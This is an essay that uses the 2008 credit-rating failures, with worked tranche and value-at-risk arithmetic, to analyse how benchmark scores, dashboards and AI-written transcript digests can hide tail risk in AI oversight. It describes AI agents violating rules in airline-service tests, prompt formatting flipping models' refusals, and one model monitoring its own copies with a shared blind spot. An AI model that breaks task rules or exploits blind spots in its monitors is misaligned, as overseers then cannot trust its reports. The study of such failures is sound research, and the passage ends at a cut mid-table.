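# How ratings, dashboards and AI-written summaries can hide catastrophic risk

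## How a complex risk becomes a single rating or a short report

People responsible for a complex system seldom observe it directly. The trustees of a pension fund that owns mortgage securities have never met the borrowers, and the manager of a company that uses AI software has not reviewed most of what the software did. Both rely on a simplified interface, meaning a short stand-in for the system, such as a letter grade, a test score or a one-paragraph summary. The principal is the person or body that the system acts for and that must make decisions based on such reports.

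A single rating or short report works well enough for ordinary purposes, but it can fail for tail risk, the chance of rare outcomes bad enough to dominate the total harm. Before 2008, investors around the world bought securities made from American home loans largely because of their credit ratings, and many of the top-rated ones then lost much of their value at the same time. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (Sornette and Woodard, 2009) compares two estimates of the damage: about $250 billion of losses on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and the securities built on them, and $4,700 billion of lost world output. The paper traces the crisis back through some 15 years of successive bubbles, so ratings were only part of the cause. The crisis is still one of the best-documented cases of people relying on good reports about a bad risk, and people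 who oversee AI systems now depend on similar reports.

### Why principals read the short version

The most obvious reason to condense a complex risk is lack of time. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech from the Bank of England, Haldane (2009) estimated how much a diligent investor would have had to read. A security backed directly by home loans came with around 200 pages of documents. A "CDO-squared", a security made from pieces of other securities that were themselves made from pieces of loan pools, required reading over 1 billion pages, which would take about 1,900 years at a page a minute without sleep.

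With AI, secrecy and the need for expertise add to the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies, because outsiders can see so little. Users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the consequences of these systems, but many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Some form of condensed report is therefore unavoidable, so the practical choice is which kind to use.

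Before releasing an AI model, its developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can or will do. The result is usually a score, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model refused. The developer collects these scores in a system card, a published report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. A regulator or corporate customer may read the card, or only its summary, and never see the test questions.

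Once the model is in use, people monitor it through other interfaces. A status display uses counts and colours to show finished tasks, errors and which safeguards are running. Automatic monitors often raise more alerts than the staff can read, so a person or another AI model has to do triage, the first sorting of alerts by urgency. Many systems are now AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent commonly ends its task by writing a report on its own work. The full record of what the agent read, wrote and did is called the transcript. Transcripts can be very long, so a second model may condense them into a digest for the human in charge.

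These interfaces can be layered on top of one another. A model may read digests of transcripts and triage alerts, and a manager may then look at a display that counts the alerts that remain. Brundage and colleagues would add further layers for good reasons. AI-written summaries could give auditors the substance of material too sensitive to share, and the public could receive a shortened or redacted version of the audit report that the company's board gets in full. They also warn of "abstraction errors", the wrong conclusions people reach when they treat a partial or simplified view as sufficient. Their example is taking a test of one component in isolation as a verdict on a whole system and the organisation that runs it.

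### Pooling and tranching

A reader can work out the financial version of this problem on paper. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pools loans or bonds and pays its investors in a fixed order of priority. Each layer of claims is called a tranche. Junior tranches absorb losses first, and senior tranches lose nothing until the tranches below them are worthless.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) uses two bonds to explain how structured finance works. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. An issuer pools the bonds and issues two $1 claims against the pool. The junior claim takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. Given the 10% default probability, the safety of the senior claim depends entirely on correlation, the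 degree to which the bonds default together.

| Outcome | Independent defaults | Perfectly correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bond defaults | 81% | 90% |
| Exactly one defaults | 18% | 0% |
| Both default | 1% | 10% |
| Junior tranche fails | 19% | 10% |
| Senior tranche fails | 1% | 10% |

Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim on the pair loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of loss, which makes it ten times safer than either bond. If they are perfectly correlated, that chance is still 10%, the same as for an ordinary bond.

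If each bond has default probability p and their default correlation is ρ, which here ranges from 0 to 1, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 10%, the senior tranche's risk is therefore 1% + 9% × ρ, and the junior tranche's is 19% − 9% × ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the senior tranche fails 5.5% of the time and the junior tranche 14.5%.

The two risks always add up to 20%, because correlation does not change the expected loss on the pool. As correlation rises, more of that loss falls on the senior tranche's investors, who paid for safety. An analyst who studied either bond alone, however long its history, would see a 10% default rate whatever the correlation, and so could not work out the senior tranche's risk.

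Larger pools make the effect stronger. With three such bonds and independent defaults, the most senior of three claims fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%. Two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the bonds. This is how banks could make very large amounts of apparently safe debt out of risky loans, and why an error about correlation could matter much more to the buyer of a tranche than to the buyer of a bond.

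### What a rating claims, and how the ratings fared

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or security is to pay what it owes. Depending on the agency and the product, it is based on either the probability of default or the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the money that would be lost. The scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, the lowest "investment grade" letters, to C. The agencies stress that they are only ranking securities from safer to riskier, but in practice the letters correspond to precise numbers. In its model for rating CDOs, Fitch assumed a yearly default rate of 0.02% for AAA corporate bonds and 0.06% for the next grade down. Over ten years, it put the AAA rate at 0.19%.

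For most of their history, the agencies had graded companies one at a time, so they could ignore whether two companies might fail together. To grade a tranche, they had to estimate how likely the assets in the pool were to default together, but they used the same letter grades. Coval and colleagues call the result an "illusion of comparability" with ordinary bonds. Some investors could buy only securities with a high enough rating, and international banking rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones.

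By 2007, roughly 60% of structured products worldwide (pooled and tranched securities, including CDOs) were rated AAA, compared with under 1% of corporate issues. The United States alone had 37,000 of these AAA-rated structured issues. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Of 30 initially AAA-rated CDO tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were downgraded to junk.

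A downgrade is a change of opinion, though, and people can lose confidence in a security that keeps paying. Falling prices are ambiguous for the same reason. According to Heitfield (2017), the main AAA tranches of mortgage securities issued in 2007 were trading at half their face value by the middle of 2008. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, examined what such securities had actually paid. Up to 2013, the AAA tranches of home-loan securities issued without a government agency's backing had lost 2.3% on average. The subprime ones had lost only 0.42%, a figure highlighted in a statistics blog post, *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Ospina and Uhlig conclude that their results challenge the usual story that bad ratings of these securities were a major factor in the crisis.

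That objection is serious, but it covers only the first layer of packaging. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) examined 727 CDOs in the layer above. They were worth $641 billion at issue, and their assets were largely tranches of mortgage securities. The paper estimated total write-downs at $420 billion. The senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average and the junior AAA tranches 80%.

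The two findings are compatible because AAA mortgage tranches could withstand much larger losses on the underlying mortgages than CDOs made from BBB tranches could. On average, losses on a pool of subprime mortgages had to reach about 23% before the AAA tranche lost its first dollar. A BBB tranche of the same pool was worthless once losses passed about 8%, and many CDOs consisted mainly of these BBB tranches. The consensus forecast in early 2007 was a loss of 3% to 5%. Losses between 8% and 23% would leave the AAA mortgage tranche without losses but ruin a CDO made from the BBB tranches, including the part rated AAA. Each round of packaging magnified errors in the estimates it relied on. The evidence shows that the AAA label covered two very different risks that a reader could not tell apart from the label, but it does not show that all AAA ratings were worthless.

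### The argument from finance to AI

Anyone who wants to carry this lesson over to AI needs an argument, since a resemblance between two kinds of report proves little. It can be put in four premises:

1. A short label leaves out information about the tail.
2. The label implies more certainty than the evidence behind it can support.
3. Exposures that look separate share a cause, so they fail together.
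4. The people or systems that a label judges can influence it, and its readers stop looking behind it.

Conclusion: a principal can see good reports until the catastrophe.

A rating or short report can hide a catastrophic risk even if nobody lies. The argument for this requires all of its premises to hold in the same system. Leaving out information is harmless if readers know what is missing and look for it. An overconfident label does limited damage if failures happen one at a time, because the early ones serve as a warning.

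A short label almost inevitably loses information. Suppose an AI agent completes 99% of its tasks correctly. The score is the same whether the remaining 1% are misspelt file names or deleted customer databases. A single number cannot show both how often failures happen and how serious they are, and a rating based on expected loss has the same defect. It is still unclear how much this matters for a given decision and whether a slightly longer report would fix it.

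If a rating conveys false certainty, more data may not correct it. Mansouri (2026) argues in *Hidden Tails* that when some outcomes stay hidden, even unlimited data collected the same way can leave tail risk unresolved. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. In an experiment with loans whose repayments were known, Mansouri masked some outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them, choosing those expected to reduce the ambiguity most. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about large losses. Recovering outcomes at random removed 16%. A principal who can choose which outcomes to recover can therefore reduce the uncertainty considerably.

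*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the pre-crisis ratings. Analysts checked their models against averages and other summaries of past data, and the paper proves that such checks do not determine the probabilities of extreme outcomes. It suggests that an agency replace its single probability with a range of conditional ones. One illustrative security has a 99.99% chance of surviving if correlation stays at its historical average, 99.50% at the historical maximum, 92% under moderate stress and 65% under severe stress. An AAA label would have conveyed only the first of those numbers.

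The counterpart in AI is the belief that a good benchmark score shows a system is safe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, argues that current approaches to regulating AI risk rely on this belief. It cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's formatting but not its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. This suggests that a safety score depends partly on formatting choices its reader isn't told about. The paper goes further and takes the result as definitive proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems, but the experiment did not measure how often such systems pass.

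Shared causes did the worst damage in finance. Cordell and colleagues explain that the rating agencies rewarded each mortgage security for drawing its loans from many parts of the country. This was sensible for a single security, but it made the securities resemble one another. A CDO earned credit for diversification by buying from a dozen issuers, even though it got much the same national mix of recent loans from each. In AI, the shared cause may be the model itself. If copies of one model do the work, report on it, sort the alerts and condense the transcripts, a single blind spot could affect all four tasks. This is so far only a possibility, and it needs separate evidence.

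Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings, and in 2006 structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue. A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had let Wall Street affect their analysis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive testified that even a very large holding of top-rated mortgage bonds would not "have excited my attention". His inattention was an intended effect of the rating, since a busy executive should be able to ignore safe assets. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.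 Outsiders often cannot tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding.

Mortgage securities had market prices, or at least price indices, that anyone could watch. One index of BBB tranches from early 2007 fell from a high of 98.35 cents on the dollar to roughly 5 by August 2008. Nothing comparable trades on the safety of an AI system. Lenders can also count their losses, because many loans default every year, although the record for subprime loans was short. Such counts barely exist for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring companies against their agents' mistakes, grades its assumptions by the quality of their evidence and uses invented scenarios where there is no public evidence. AI does have better records in one respect, because a company can keep a complete transcript of everything its agent read, wrote and did. The company can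 also run the same model on the same task again, which mortgage investors could not do with the housing market.

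## What a rating leaves out: when losses come and how uncertain the estimate is

A rating that reflects only the probability of default doesn't show when losses are likely to come. Two investments that are equally likely to fail get the same rating, even if one could fail at any time for reasons of its own and the other would fail only in a general crisis, when its owner is losing money on everything else and cannot find a buyer. The rating also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, since it is the same whether the agency had sixty years of records to work from or five.

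Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, argued that because of these two gaps, ratings gave investors no clear signal about the risks in mortgage securities. The paper puts numbers on the claim that a short label leaves out information about the tail.

### When the losses come

Heitfield, then at the Federal Reserve Board, used a stripped-down version of the model behind the agencies' own CDO ratings. Each borrower has a score for financial health over the coming year:

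Y = √w × X + √(1 − w) × U

X is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and U is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the economy matters. A borrower defaults when Y falls below a threshold, and the threshold's position gives every loan the same overall default probability, p. For a particular state of the economy, the default probability is

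Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √w × X) / √(1 − w)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

With p = 10% and w = 0.2, 7.6% of borrowers default when the economy is exactly average (X = 0). When the economy is so poor that only 2% of years are worse (X = −2.05), about 34% default. The 10% figure is correct as a long-run average, but the default rate in a single year can be very different.

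Pooling loans averages out the borrowers' individual luck, but not the risk of a bad economy, which affects them all. Suppose a lender loses 45% of a loan's value when the borrower defaults. Holding a pool of 100 loans instead of a single loan cuts the chance of losing more than a fifth of the money from 10% to 0.6%. But in the worst 2% of economic conditions, it raises the chance of losing more than a tenth of the money from 41% to 99.9%.

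Tranching concentrates the effect. Heitfield compared one ordinary loan with the senior tranches of several pools, giving each tranche just enough protection to bring its default probability to about 0.9%. The last column below is the default probability in the worst 2% of conditions, multiplied by 2% and divided by the overall default probability.

| Investment | Pool losses it can withstand | Default probability overall | Default probability in the worst 2% of conditions | Share of defaults that fall in those conditions |
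|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loan | n/a | 0.90% | 7.86% | 17% |
| Senior tranche, 25 loans | 20% | 0.85% | 32.25% | 76% |
| Senior tranche, 100 loans | 18.5% | 0.90% | 42.95% | 95% |
| Senior tranche, very large pool | 18% | 0.92% | 45.82% | nearly 100% |

An agency that grades by default probability would give all four the same letter. About five in six of the single loan's defaults happen outside the worst conditions, while the tranche of the very large pool hardly ever defaults except in a crisis. The tranche therefore has the better record in ordinary years, and an investor comparing the two over a quiet decade would pick it as safer. Better diversification makes this problem worse, because the issuer uses it to earn the same grade with less protection.

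The price of a security should depend on when its losses come. Coval and colleagues compared senior tranches with catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell and which pay in full unless a disaster such as a hurricane or an earthquake occurs. A hurricane rarely brings down the world economy, so a catastrophe bond adds little risk for an investor who holds many other assets. A senior tranche with the same rating fails when most other assets are also doing badly, so its buyers should demand much more interest. Senior tranches did pay somewhat more than corporate bonds with the same rating, which made them look like a bargain, but the economists estimated that the extra interest was far too low for the risk.

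In 2007, Standard & Poor's still maintained that an AAA corporate bond and an AAA securitized issue should have the same credit quality, and buyers had little reason to think otherwise. This weakens the defence that the agencies never promised to forecast behaviour in a crisis. Heitfield accepts that defence up to a point, because both ratings can be accurate if the two securities have the same overall default probability.

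In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors questioned Fitch on a conference call about its model for subprime securities. Fitch's staff explained that the model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage a year. If prices stayed flat for a long time, they said, "our model would start to break down". If prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch's analysts evidently knew that the rating depended on rising house prices and explained this when asked, but the AAA rating itself did not show it.

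### How a small error grows

Even a grade that ignores timing depends on an estimate of p, which can be wrong. In *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance*, a Marginal Revolution blog post, the economist Alex Tabarrok adapts an example from a book by Robert Pozen to show how much damage a small error in that estimate can do.

An issuer pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 5%, nothing. It sells 100 tranches against the pool. The first pays $1 only if no mortgage defaults, the second pays if at most one does, and so on, so the tenth pays if at most nine do. If defaults are independent, the tenth tranche's probability of failure follows from the binomial formula:

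P(at least 10 defaults) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 9

C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 100 mortgages default. For p = 5%, the tenth tranche has a 2.82% chance of failing, and the 90 tranches above it are safer. The issuer can then collect the tenth tranches of 100 such pools and repeat the procedure. With p = 2.82%, the same formula gives the tenth tranche of the new CDO a failure probability of about 0.05%.

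Now suppose that the true default risk of the mortgages was 6% all along.

| | If mortgage default risk is 5% | If it is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth tranche of a mortgage pool | 2.82% | 7.75% |
| Tenth tranche of a CDO made from those tranches | 0.05% | 24.7% |

An owner of the mortgages would have seen one extra default per hundred, but for the owner of the CDO tranche, the chance of losing everything rose from about one in 1,800 to one in four. The CDO tranche fails when ten of the 100 tranches beneath it fail, and the correction moved the expected number of failures much closer to ten, from 2.8 to 7.75. Ten failures would have been very unlikely under the original estimate but are only a little worse than average under the corrected one.

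Both rounds of the calculation assume independence, between mortgages and between pools. Tabarrok notes that correlation would complicate the arithmetic but wouldn't remove the amplification. The example is useful because it shows that pools can do badly together without contagion. No default makes another more likely, but all 100 pools do worse than expected because the same mistaken estimate went into each.

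An error of that size is easy to make. Heitfield simulated an analyst estimating a default probability whose true value is 10%, with an unlimited number of loans to observe each year. With ten years of data, 90% of the estimates fell between 6.3% and 14.5%, and with thirty years, between 7.8% and 12.5%. Narrowing the range further would take more years of data, not more loans, because all the loans in a given year are exposed to the same economy.

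This error carries over into the estimate of the tranche's default risk. For a senior tranche whose true default probability was 0.91% a year, thirty years of data still gave estimates from 0.34% to 1.81%. On the scale that Fitch used for corporate bonds, that range runs from about BBB+, which is investment grade, to about BB−, which is not. With five years of data, the estimates ranged from 0.03%, close to AAA, to 3.5%, around B. An ordinary loan with the same default risk needed only about a sixth as many years of data for the same precision. Heitfield also made the task artificially easy by assuming that the analyst already knew how much weight to give the economy and how much each default would lose. Large-scale subprime lending was so recent that nobody had thirty years of data on it.

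### CDOs built from CDOs

Coval and colleagues tested the same weakness with correlated defaults by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors would recover half its value if it did. The default correlation was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. Each pool backed three tranches. The junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. Because each default wiped out only half of a bond's value, the middle tranche lost money only if more than 12 of the 100 bonds defaulted, and the senior tranche only if more than 24 did.

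The bonds themselves would have earned BB+, just below investment grade. The economists rated each tranche by comparing its simulated default rate with Fitch's figures. The middle tranche earned BBB−, and the senior tranche, which held 88% of the money, earned AAA. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the pool in the same proportions. In this CDO-squared, both the middle and the senior tranche earned AAA, so 94% of a pool made entirely of BBB− tranches, the lowest investment grade, was now rated AAA.

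Next they changed one assumption at a time and graded everything again:

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, first CDO | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| Senior, first CDO | AAA | A+ | BBB− | AAA | A+ |
| Middle, CDO-squared | AAA | B+ | C | BBB− | too low to rate |
| Senior, CDO-squared | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

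Three of these four tranches initially had the same rating. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared lost a quarter of its expected payments when the correlation was 0.60, and half when default risk was 10%. The senior tranche of the first CDO held up much better. Doubling the default risk cut its expected payments by just 0.01%, but its rating still fell to A+ because the differences in risk between the top ratings are so small. Coval and colleagues thought a serious loss on this tranche was implausible without an economic catastrophe.

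That fits what happened to the first layer of mortgage securities. Ospina and Uhlig found small average losses on the AAA tranches. They also judge that the agencies misrated them only modestly, and that a small share of all securities accounted for most of the losses.

The reassuring result in the bottom row of the table depends heavily on the assumption that the 40 pools were independent. Real mortgage pools resembled one another, and the senior AAA tranches of CDOs built on them suffered heavy losses. Even in the simulation, the senior AAA tranche fell to B− once default risk reached 12.5%.

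According to Moody's, CDOs backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Cordell and colleagues found that banks largely failed to sell the lower-rated tranches of mortgage CDOs to outside investors and repackaged them into further CDOs. Banks thus built new AAA securities from the tranches most sensitive to errors in the estimates.

### Value-at-risk and the losses beyond it

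Banks condense the risk of whole portfolios in a similar way. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should stay within with a given probability over a given period. If the one-year 99% value-at-risk is $10 million, the bank expects to lose no more than $10 million in 99 years out of 100. The figure marks where the worst 1% begins and contains nothing about how bad that 1% is. Two invented portfolios make the point:

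| Probability | Loss on portfolio A | Loss on portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | none |
| 4% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $12 million | $500 million |

A and B both have a 99% value-at-risk of $10 million. A bank with $100 million of capital could own A indefinitely, but B would eventually bankrupt it.

Adding up value-at-risk figures from different desks can mislead as well. If two independent loans of $1 million each have a 0.9% chance of total loss, each has a 99% value-at-risk of zero, because it repays in full more than 99% of the time. The chance that at least one defaults is about 1.8%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is $1 million, but a manager who added the separate figures would get zero. A bank can also lower its value-at-risk figure by changing the model behind it, as JPMorgan did in 2012.

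One remedy is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, which is $12 million for A and $500 million for B. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has since replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its capital rules for trading. Expected shortfall reflects the size of the worst losses, but it is more uncertain than value-at-risk because the bank has to estimate the average of losses it may never have experienced. It also does not show whether the losses would come in a general crisis.

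### What a score leaves out about an AI model

The usual score for an AI model is the share of test questions it answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a score hides. The team, from Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. They gave the questions to 18 models, several times each.

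The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They reached 100% on a lenient measure, which counts a family as solved if the model succeeds at least once in four attempts. On a strict measure, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Other models fell much further. Among 12 representative models, all scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, but the lowest score on the strict one was 18.6%.

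The single-try score could not have shown this, because models with different patterns of failure can get the same score. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will answer the other 97% correctly all four times. If it fails at random, it will answer only 88.5% of the questions (0.97⁴) correctly all four times. The difference matters to users because they can learn to avoid a fixed set of hard questions. The perfect results on the lenient measure suggest that the best models could do all of these tasks but did not do them every time.

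The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general. The team built every question from one that at least one of five reference models had got wrong at least once in four tries, which screened out tasks all five could already do reliably. This selection matters little for the comparison between single-try and consistent success, but 86% is not an estimate of how reliable a model would be in an office.

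Requiring consistency also doesn't account for severity. A miscounted mug and a misread drug dose each count as one wrong answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes heavy-tailed severity as common among AI agents, meaning that most of their failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The paper proposes that assessors ask whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. An average score doesn't show this, or how severe the failures are.

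Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did try to measure severity. They ran 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, repeating each task five times. One set simulated an airline's customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Another AI model then read the records of the runs, looked for broken rules and marked each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

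safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

This is an expected-loss rating, so it can give frequent minor violations and rare severe ones the same score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, and so does an agent that commits a severe one in 2.5% of its tasks (1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975). The weights also cap how much any harm can count, because the worst possible event counts only four times as much as a minor violation. As a precaution, Rabanser and colleagues publish frequency and severity separately. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they say, averaging would hide tail risks.

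Newer models broke the rules less often in these tests, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the public website for the results, reports that high-severity violations persist. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

A precise-looking percentage can also hide how uncertain a score is. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26, the models' accuracy rose significantly.

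AI evaluators can test when failures come by creating bad conditions, whereas mortgage analysts could not stage a national fall in house prices. Rabanser's team made software tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded the instructions, then divided accuracy under each disturbance by normal accuracy. Most models coped well with the technical faults, but some did markedly worse with reworded instructions. These ratios are the equivalent of Heitfield's default probability under stress, but only for the disturbances the team tested.

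Testing one agent at a time doesn't show how failures will be spread across many copies. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each doing one task a day, a 1% failure rate could mean about 100 unrelated mistakes a day, or none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The company needs to know which, because staff can handle the first pattern as routine work, while the second could overwhelm them. Neither *Humanity's First Exam* nor the Princeton tests measure whether copies fail together. Whether different AI models make the same errors is a separate empirical question.

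### The case for a coarse label

The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström have argued that in some markets the missing information serves a purpose. In their account, debt trades easily because nobody needs to investigate it.

If a security promises $80 and the assets behind it will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, the holder gets $80 either way and gains nothing by finding out which. Buyers and sellers can trade without studying the assets or fearing that the other side knows more. Studying them would waste effort, and people who hadn't done it would hesitate to trade with those who had. On this view, a coarse label such as AAA lets people use a security almost like cash.

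Suppose bad news then arrives, and the assets will be worth either $60 or $100. The security will pay either $60 or $80, for an average of $70. Buyers now have a reason to investigate, because learning the true value before paying $70 would avoid a $10 loss half the time, which makes the knowledge worth $5. An uninformed buyer also has to wonder why the seller is selling. A seller who knows that the security will pay $80 won't sell it for $70, so the securities on offer will tend to be those that will pay $60. Buyers therefore withdraw, and even owners of good securities cannot sell them.

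Coval and colleagues report that US issuance of structured products peaked at about $100 billion a quarter around the start of 2007 and fell below $5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2008. Prices of AAA subprime tranches collapsed over the same period, although their eventual losses were small. Ospina and Uhlig found that later issues did no worse than earlier ones. Heitfield cautions that part of the fall in prices reflected a general shortage of buyers and a higher price for bearing risk. Investors who had to sell in 2008 received these low prices even though most of the securities would eventually pay.

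The defence of coarse labels applies only partly to AI. A hospital or a school cannot repeat a developer's safety tests before using a model, so a published score is useful. But Dang, Gorton and Holmström's argument depends on both sides being equally ignorant, and an AI developer has test results and internal records that its customers have never seen. The main benefit they describe, easy resale, does not apply to these customers either, because a hospital that loses confidence in its model has nothing to sell and must either keep using it or do without.

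## How much evidence a "safe" label needs

A hospital that chooses an AI model because of its published safety label needs to know how often such labels are wrong. That depends on how good the test is and how common unsafe models are among those tested. In *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, the mathematician Marco Pollanen applies this point to credit ratings and asks whether the agencies could have kept the promise of an AAA rating with the data they had. The same arithmetic can be used to check whether any safety label implies more certainty than its evidence supports.

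### The precision bound

Suppose that a share π of the candidates for a label are good, meaning that they will get through some fixed period without failing. A test passes a share S of the good candidates and a share F of the bad ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a candidate with the label is good:

P(good, given the label) = πS / [πS + (1 − π)F]

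Dividing the top and bottom by F replaces S and F with the discrimination ratio, Λ = S/F, which is the pass rate for good candidates divided by the pass rate for bad ones. A test that passes 80% of good candidates and 2% of bad ones has a ratio of 40.

P(good, given the label) = πΛ / [πΛ + (1 − π)]

If the label promises a reliability of at least τ, this probability must be at least τ. Solving for Λ gives Pollanen's precision bound:

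Λ ≥ [τ/(1 − τ)] × [(1 − π)/π]

The left-hand bracket is the odds that the label promises, and the right-hand bracket is the odds that a candidate is bad before testing. For a promise of 99.99%, the left-hand bracket is 9,999. If half the candidates are good, the right-hand bracket is 1, so the test must pass good candidates about 10,000 times as often as bad ones. If an agency tested 10,000 candidates of each kind and passed every good one, it could pass only one bad one.

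| Share of candidates that are good | Ratio needed for 99.9% reliability | Ratio needed for 99.99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 110 | 1,100 |
| 70% | 430 | 4,300 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 2,300 | 23,300 |

The top row helps explain why AAA ratings worked for companies. Few companies seek an AAA rating unless they are very sound, so Pollanen assumes that about 99% of such candidates are good, and a ratio of about 100 is enough. For CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007, Pollanen assumes that 50% were good and calls this generous, because more than 80% of the AAA-rated CDO bonds from 2006 and 2007 ended up with junk ratings.

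That 50% is open to challenge. Pollanen counts a downgrade to junk within five years as a failure, but some downgraded securities kept paying. The figure also relies on hindsight, since an agency in 2006 did not know that house prices would crash. If it had put the chance of a crash at 10%, and expected half the candidates to fail in a crash and none otherwise, π would have been 95% and the required ratio about 530 instead of 10,000.

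### What credit models could achieve

Researchers usually grade a credit model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen good case a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and published credit models typically reach 0.80 to 0.90. To convert AUCs into discrimination ratios, Pollanen assumes that the scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width.

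| AUC | Ratio if the test passes 1 in 1,000 bad cases | Ratio if it passes 1 in 10,000 bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 52 | 121 |
| 0.90 | 101 | 283 |
| 0.95 | 222 | 818 |
| 0.99 | 579 | 3,339 |

On this assumption, the better published models reach ratios of roughly 50 to 300, far short of 10,000 and also short of the 530 in the less strict calculation. Reaching even these ratios means rejecting most good cases. A model with an AUC of 0.90 that passes one in 1,000 bad cases passes only about 10% of the good ones. If it passes one in 10,000 bad cases, it passes less than 3% of the good ones.

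Pollanen then takes 100 as a benchmark for the best ratio that the pre-crisis data could support, and says this is not an estimate. Under the bell-curve model, the ratio has no upper limit, because a stricter test always raises it while passing fewer good cases. The benchmark therefore makes sense only for an agency that has to award the label fairly often. If half the candidates are good, a model with an AUC of 0.90 can reach a ratio of about 100 when the agency must give the label to at least 5% of all candidates, but only about 4.5 when it must give the label to half of them.

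Pollanen replies that the burden of proof lies with the agency. Anyone who promises 99.99% reliability should have evidence of a ratio near 10,000, and the published record contains none. This demand is fair, but the claim that the AAA standard was impossible to meet still depends on a number nobody has measured.

The same paper reports that the ratings fell short of the standard by a factor of about 90,000. This factor comes from the worst group of CDOs, in which about 90% of the AAA tranches failed by Pollanen's definition. The odds that an AAA tranche in that group was good were 1 to 9, when the rating was supposed to mean odds of 9,999 to 1. The factor doesn't show why the ratings fell short. The cause could equally be poor data, poor models or a wish to please issuers.

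### Why repackaging cannot add evidence

Pollanen's ceiling theorem concerns the best ratio that any test could reach with a given set of data. An invented example with AI agents shows how it works. Suppose that the transcript of every run contains one of three patterns:

| Pattern in the transcript | Share of safe runs | Share of harmful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unusual commands | 60% | 1% | 60 |
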